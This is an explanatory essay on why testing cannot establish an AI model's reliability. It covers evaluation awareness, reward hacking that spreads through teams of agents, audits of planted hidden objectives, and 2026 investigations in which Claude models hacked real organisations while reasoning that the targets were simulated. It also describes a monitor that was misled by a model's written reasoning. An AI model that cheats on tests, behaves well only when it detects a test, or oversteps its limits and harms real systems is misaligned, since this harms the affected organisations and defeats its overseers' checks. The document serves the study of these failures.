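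Even a fresh test can mislead if people use the model differently from the testers. Suppose a model fails on one programming question in a million and one medical question in 10,000. If 99 per cent of the test questions are about programming and the rest are medical, it will fail about twice per million questions. If a hospital then adopts it and half of all questions become medical, it will fail about 50 times per million, although the model has not changed. Littlewood and Strigini say that testers cannot reliably predict from tests in one setting how a program will perform in another. The problem is worse when attackers search for inputs that make the model fail, because those inputs are nothing like a random sample.

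### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Two models can pass the same test equally well but make different predictions about new situations. For example, a simple epidemic model has one number for how many people each infected person infects per day at the start, and another for the share of infected people who recover each day. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate equal to the first number minus the second.

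| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| New infections per infected person per day | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Share recovering each day | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of the population infected at the peak | 15% | 30% |

Two models of an epidemic can fit data from the first few weeks equally well even though one predicts a peak twice as high as the other. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google used an epidemic model of this kind to introduce what they called underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere.

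Researchers trained image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on images that the researchers had distorted. The accuracy of networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs also varied more when the photographs came from a type of camera that was not in the training data.

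Later work suggests ordinary tests are still informative. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues compared many image-recognition models and found that those with higher accuracy on the usual test generally also did better on new kinds of images, with some exceptions. A test can therefore be good for ranking models without showing how a particular one will behave in an unfamiliar situation. For example, Dubiński and colleagues' models passed the standard tests but had hidden misalignment.

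Scorzato goes further and argues that reliability can't rest on statistics alone, which directly opposes computational reliabilism. Infinitely many models fit any set of data, however large, so any estimate of a model's future errors relies on assumptions that the data alone cannot justify. He argues that people can judge those assumptions only if they can interpret the model. Doctors relied on aspirin before they knew how it worked, which counts against the claim that people always need such knowledge. But they gave it to patients much like those who had already taken it, and Scorzato's argument is stronger when conditions change.

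### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed the excess.

A language model can also respond to signs that it is being tested, without being designed to. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues reported that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, but not as well as people could. Developers and outside testers have also counted how often models mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. Published rates range from a few per cent of test conversations to more than half, depending on the model and the test. These counts probably miss some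 cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and written reasoning is becoming a less useful guide to what models do.

A model's ability to recognise tests matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99.9 per cent of them. Of three million trials without a failure, only about 3,000 would then be informative, so the highest plausible failure rate in real use would be one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. The testers would not know this unless they could separately measure how often the model recognised a test.

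Barez and colleagues likewise warn that safety measures based on behaviour are unreliable when a model deceives its testers. Testers can make their tests more realistic, for example by using records of real conversations. But the most dangerous situations, such as a chance to sabotage a company, are rare in those records, so testers have to invent them. A model may find invented situations easier to recognise as tests.

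### What counts as the whole system

Testing a complete model may still mean testing only one component of a larger system. Many companies now use groups of AI agents (models that use tools and work with little supervision) that read and build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies how this changes the agents' behaviour.

Vaid gave the agents programming problems that came with a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid told them not to cheat, for example by writing code that simply returned the wrong answer the test expected, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of their code, with each piece labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not. Of the agents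 that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

All these agents used the same model with the same weights. Someone who tested the model alone could have measured the 7 per cent accurately and still been badly wrong about how it would behave in a team.

Both the other agents and the instructions influenced cheating. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it. Among agents in teams with an empty file who weren't told this, only 4 of 68 cheated. The instructions are therefore also part of the system that needs testing.

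A good component did not make the team safe either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (about a third) also cheated, nearly all of them after seeing it labelled as rejected.

These figures do not show how often real teams of agents cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results also varied between models and problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the next problem.

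The experiments also show that researchers can investigate a group by changing one part at a time, as climate modellers do to trace errors. With both the labels and the sentence about acceptance, 81 of 84 agents copied a cheat. Removing only the labels reduced this to 74, and removing only the sentence reduced it to 68. In another experiment, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, and copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent.

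On Parker's view, what counts as the whole system depends on the purpose. If a company wants a team of agents to maintain its software, it should test the team with the tools, instructions and human supervisors the team will have in practice. But a model's developer often doesn't know how customers will use it. Wallis (2026) raises a related problem for scientific data in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, arguing that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard when the people who produce the data are separate from those who use it.

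The developer could not test every combination in advance anyway. Ten models, 20 sets of tools and 50 sets of instructions make 10,000 combinations. Three million trials of each would total 30 billion, not counting tests of two or more agents together.

### What a few difficult tests can show

A simple count of trials doesn't reflect that some tests are much more likely than others to reveal a fault. Suppose a model fails on half of all legal questions written in Morse code and on nothing else, and that two in a million uses involve such questions. The overall failure rate is one in a million, so testers who choose inputs at random need about three million trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Testers who suspect this fault need only five such questions for a 97 per cent chance, since 1 − 0.5⁵ is about 0.97.

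Parker likewise says that the support a test gives depends on how difficult the test was to pass as well as on the number of trials. The ice-age simulation that exposed the hidden error in the climate model CESM2 was a difficult test.

Difficult tests are less informative about software than about bridges. If a bridge holds twice its normal load, engineers can be confident that it will hold lighter loads, because adding weight only increases the strain. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such scale of stress, and that it fails because of particular combinations of events. A language model that solves a very hard problem can still get an easy one wrong. Scorzato describes pictures that look identical to ones an image-recognition network classifies correctly, but that the network misclassifies while reporting more than 99 per cent confidence.

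Testers can also combine different kinds of evidence, such as a developer's past success. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that past success adds little when there are few past cases. If a method has worked n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should expect it to work the next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next attempt still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining such evidence with a long test brings only a modest improvement.

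In 2011 they objected to readers who had treated their argument as setting a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much people know about similar systems. They also recommended separating the claim that a system rarely fails from the claim that it has no faults. If engineers have good reason to be 99 per cent sure that a certain fault is absent, the chance that it will ever cause a failure is at most 1 per cent, however often people use the system. But a system with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each use will almost certainly fail within a day if people use it a billion times a day.

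A count of clean trials can hardly provide that kind of assurance, but a proof or knowledge of how the system works might. Knowledge of the parts can also suggest which difficult tests to run, as knowledge of CLIP's neurons for pictures and written names did. But a test aimed at one fault may not reveal others. If the model that fails on Morse code also has a fault that appears only in questions about chess, the five Morse code questions will not reveal it.

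## What laboratories find when they investigate misbehaviour

When developers know that a model has misbehaved, they can look for the cause of that failure instead of guessing which faults to test for. Climate modellers did this when CESM2 simulated an ice age that was too cold. The cause might be a component of the network, something in its training, or the situation people put it in. Laboratories have investigated faults they planted and faults nobody intended. So far they have been better at finding which situations trigger a behaviour than which components produce it.

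### A hidden objective planted on purpose

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe training a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about such flaws, for example that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also began to exploit flaws left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

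Four teams that did not know the model's objective had about three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team failed, and it could only send the model messages and read its replies.

This is good evidence that wider access helps, but weaker evidence that looking inside the network does. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, which included the invented documents. A team could find the objective by reading those documents, without identifying any component. To separate the effects of the two, the organisers would have needed one team with only the weights and another with only the data.

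A later Anthropic paper, *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), reports that an AI agent investigating the same model found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave agents a new tool for reading a network's internal activity. In a test investigating a deliberately misaligned model, these agents did better than agents with other tools and could succeed without the training data.

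A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the network into a written description. The second estimates the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the estimates are close to the original numbers, so the description has to carry information about them.

Accurate rebuilding from a description does not prove that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. If one person describes a picture over the telephone and another draws it correctly, the description was informative, but the two might have been using a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods.

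Even a true description would not identify the component responsible, just as a thermometer can show that a room is too hot without showing which heater is on.

### Faults that researchers traced to something inside

Researchers have sometimes gone further with faults that nobody planted. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel and colleagues examined how "harm pressure" affects Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to multiple-choice questions. They traced a fault to one feature, and steering that feature raised the model's accuracy from 48.1 to 93 per cent. This is component-level understanding of a narrow fault, although Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

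Researchers also exposed a problem with a whole-system test by changing a model's internal activity. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. Smith and colleagues explain that the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers then found a direction in its internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8 per cent of cases.

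The 8 per cent figure showed that the zero was misleading, and the researchers did not need to explain the rest of the network to get this result. The figure isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the change only partly removed the model's ability to recognise tests, and subtracting a direction can disturb other behaviour too.

### The incidents of 2026

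In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning (or "chain of thought", the text a model produces before it acts or answers) kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September its researchers thought they should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models wrote. They now blamed two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness in pursuit of the task.

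They had four kinds of evidence:

- the models' actions and written reasoning
- the models' answers when researchers stopped the record of an incident partway through and asked a question
- "resampling", in which researchers edited the record and ran the model again from that point
- readings of internal activity, from natural language autoencoders and from a tool that compares the activity with what usually precedes a given word

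The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. To find out whether it could recognise signs of the real internet, the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident, without the preceding context. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real for only about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could therefore usually recognise the signs, but in context it explained them away or ignored them.

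Recognising signs that the internet was real would not have been enough to stop Mythos 5. The researchers resampled from the point where it was about to settle on a harmful plan and added such signs. The share of reruns in which its reasoning mentioned that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it acted outside the test in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without the added signs. When the researchers inserted an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet, it always abandoned its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan.

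The timing of an instruction also mattered. A reminder to use only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in 40 per cent when the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The researchers changed one thing at a time in the record and measured how often the model went on to interact with the company's system.

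| Change to the record | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 continued |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| Notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| Direct message forbidding access | 0% |

With the notice in place, nearly all the remaining activity was read-only. So the two models misbehaved in similar ways but responded to different corrections, and a developer who looked only at the damage might have chosen the wrong correction.

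### What the internal evidence added

The internal readings were much less decisive. When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, activity associated with words like "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6 per cent of positions in the text, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar passages. The model had written no such words. The activity might indicate doubt that the model left out, but it was only 1.4 times as common as in the similar passages, which is too small a difference to identify the sentences where this happened.

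The autoencoder's descriptions pointed the same way. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the internet simulated, they indicated that it was real. For 4 per cent of the model's reassuring answers to questions, they included phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing a justification at the time, so the tool may only have been describing the text. Anthropic's researchers call the internal evidence inconclusive by itself.

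Both main conclusions would stand without the evidence from the internal tools. The evidence for biased reasoning comes mainly from comparing the model's outputs in different contexts, and the evidence for recklessness mainly from its actions and the reruns. Outputs alone could not settle whether the written reasoning was sincere. The internal tools helped the researchers investigate that question but did not settle it. The researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

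The researchers also could not tell whether one model's good behaviour was luck. An internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but when they reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 200 actions about 68 per cent of the time (1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68). But if the same bias kept it going every time, it might never have stopped.

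The investigation also did not find a single root cause in training. Classifiers flagged milder forms of biased reasoning in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0 per cent late in it, so training did not seem to be making such reasoning more common.

The best clue came from a decision about which version of Mythos 5 to release. Anthropic had trained one version with tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made success impossible. It trained a second version without these tasks, and also penalised that version for asking users unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version more usable, and the company released it. Comparing the two breaks Stephen Schneider's rule that modellers should change one thing at a time.

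Researchers later took a copy of the model from midway through training and gave it a broader set of tasks that teach appropriate limits. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released model, which started from the same point, scored about 4.1. Anthropic now thinks removing the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the problem, but it does not fully understand why Mythos 5 was so much worse than other models.

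Language models graded the records behind most of these figures, and the researchers could not check every grade by hand. They trust comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. The company was also investigating its own products, and it has agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation.

### A second investigation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found similar behaviour in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations.

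AISI's researchers recreated the situation in simulations and questioned the model about it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

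It is less clear whether newer models have improved. In Anthropic's own simulated version of the hacking tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so it is hard to say how they would behave in a real incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of tests explains the lower rates.

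More runs of the same simulation would not resolve this disagreement. Repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on the newer models might help, because researchers could see whether harmful actions became more common when they weakened the models' ability to recognise a test.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Interpretability researchers have increasingly chosen questions of this kind over complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team announced its shift to "pragmatic interpretability" in December 2025. Smith and colleagues write that they now try to work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of very capable AI, and choose those where their skills give them an advantage.

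They also want to use experiments to check whether they are making progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda recommends "proxy tasks", measurable stand-ins for the real problem, such as finding a planted objective. A team can check whether it found the objective, but it is hard to measure how close anyone has come to understanding a whole network.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It still does some basic science, but now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason for the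 change is demand, since investigations like those of the 2026 incidents often depend on knowing what was happening inside a model when it acted.

The other main reason is that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to readers than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, investigators will have less of the evidence that Anthropic's September assessment relied on most.

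Written reasoning can also mislead when there is plenty of it. When Anthropic applied one of its monitoring programs to the Mythos 5 incident, the program flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning had led the program to treat everything as simulated. After researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the program flagged about 50 per cent.

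These are strong reasons to study what happens inside models, but they do not show that complete understanding is impossible. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models with small circuits, replied to the pragmatic turn by arguing that the field was still making progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits and that researchers had good ideas left to try.

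Cammarata, who thinks most neurons are readable, is also optimistic. If he is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits directly, using AI agents to run experiments on a large scale. The narrower approach was attractive partly because complete understanding takes so much work, and this would reduce that work. But his evidence so far is more about what individual neurons do than about how they combine to produce a decision like those in the 2026 incidents.

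Researchers also have a practical reason to keep working on complete explanations. Tools such as natural language autoencoders can invent things, and investigators need an independent way to detect this. A better account of the network's parts could provide one.

### Partial knowledge combined with whole-system tests

The two laboratories now favour an approach between the two extremes. Researchers test the complete model, and when it fails, they learn as much about its inside as they need to explain the failure. The NCAR team repaired CESM2 in much the same way.

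However, the NCAR team replaced parts of its climate model, while Anthropic's researchers mostly changed what the language model read. Their reruns showed that a direct prohibition stops Opus 4.7 and that vague signs that the situation is real do not stop Mythos 5. This is mainly what O'Loughlin and colleagues call statistical understanding, because it relates outputs to inputs. Steering the feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to swapping a cloud scheme, because it changed something inside the model.

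A network's weights have no stated purpose, unlike the limit on ice crystals in CESM2, but people choose its training tasks and rewards for reasons they can state. This may be why the clearest explanations of misbehaviour so far, including OpenAI's explanation of the goblins, trace it to something in training. Such an explanation can be enough to fix the misbehaviour, but it is less useful for predicting what else the same training changed.

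A climate model also behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. The NCAR team could therefore rerun the ice age simulation after the repair and trust the result, which developers cannot do with a language model that can detect simulated scenarios.

Even weak internal evidence can make whole-system checks more efficient. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains misbehaviour that the outputs do not reveal, and an internal signal appears in half of those runs and in 2 per cent of the others. In 100,000 runs, the signal would flag 50 of the 100 bad runs and 1,998 harmless ones. Investigators checking only flagged runs would find a bad one about every 41 runs instead of every 1,000. The signal would not prove whether any particular run was bad, and investigators who relied on it alone would miss the other 50 bad runs.

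Investigators also have to know what to look for. Anthropic's initial search of about 141,000 records missed one of the four incidents. The company then searched roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access and had a model review the 9.2 million it flagged, but found no other incidents as serious. Its tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, because none combined a hacking task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the situation was real. Anthropic has since added such a test.
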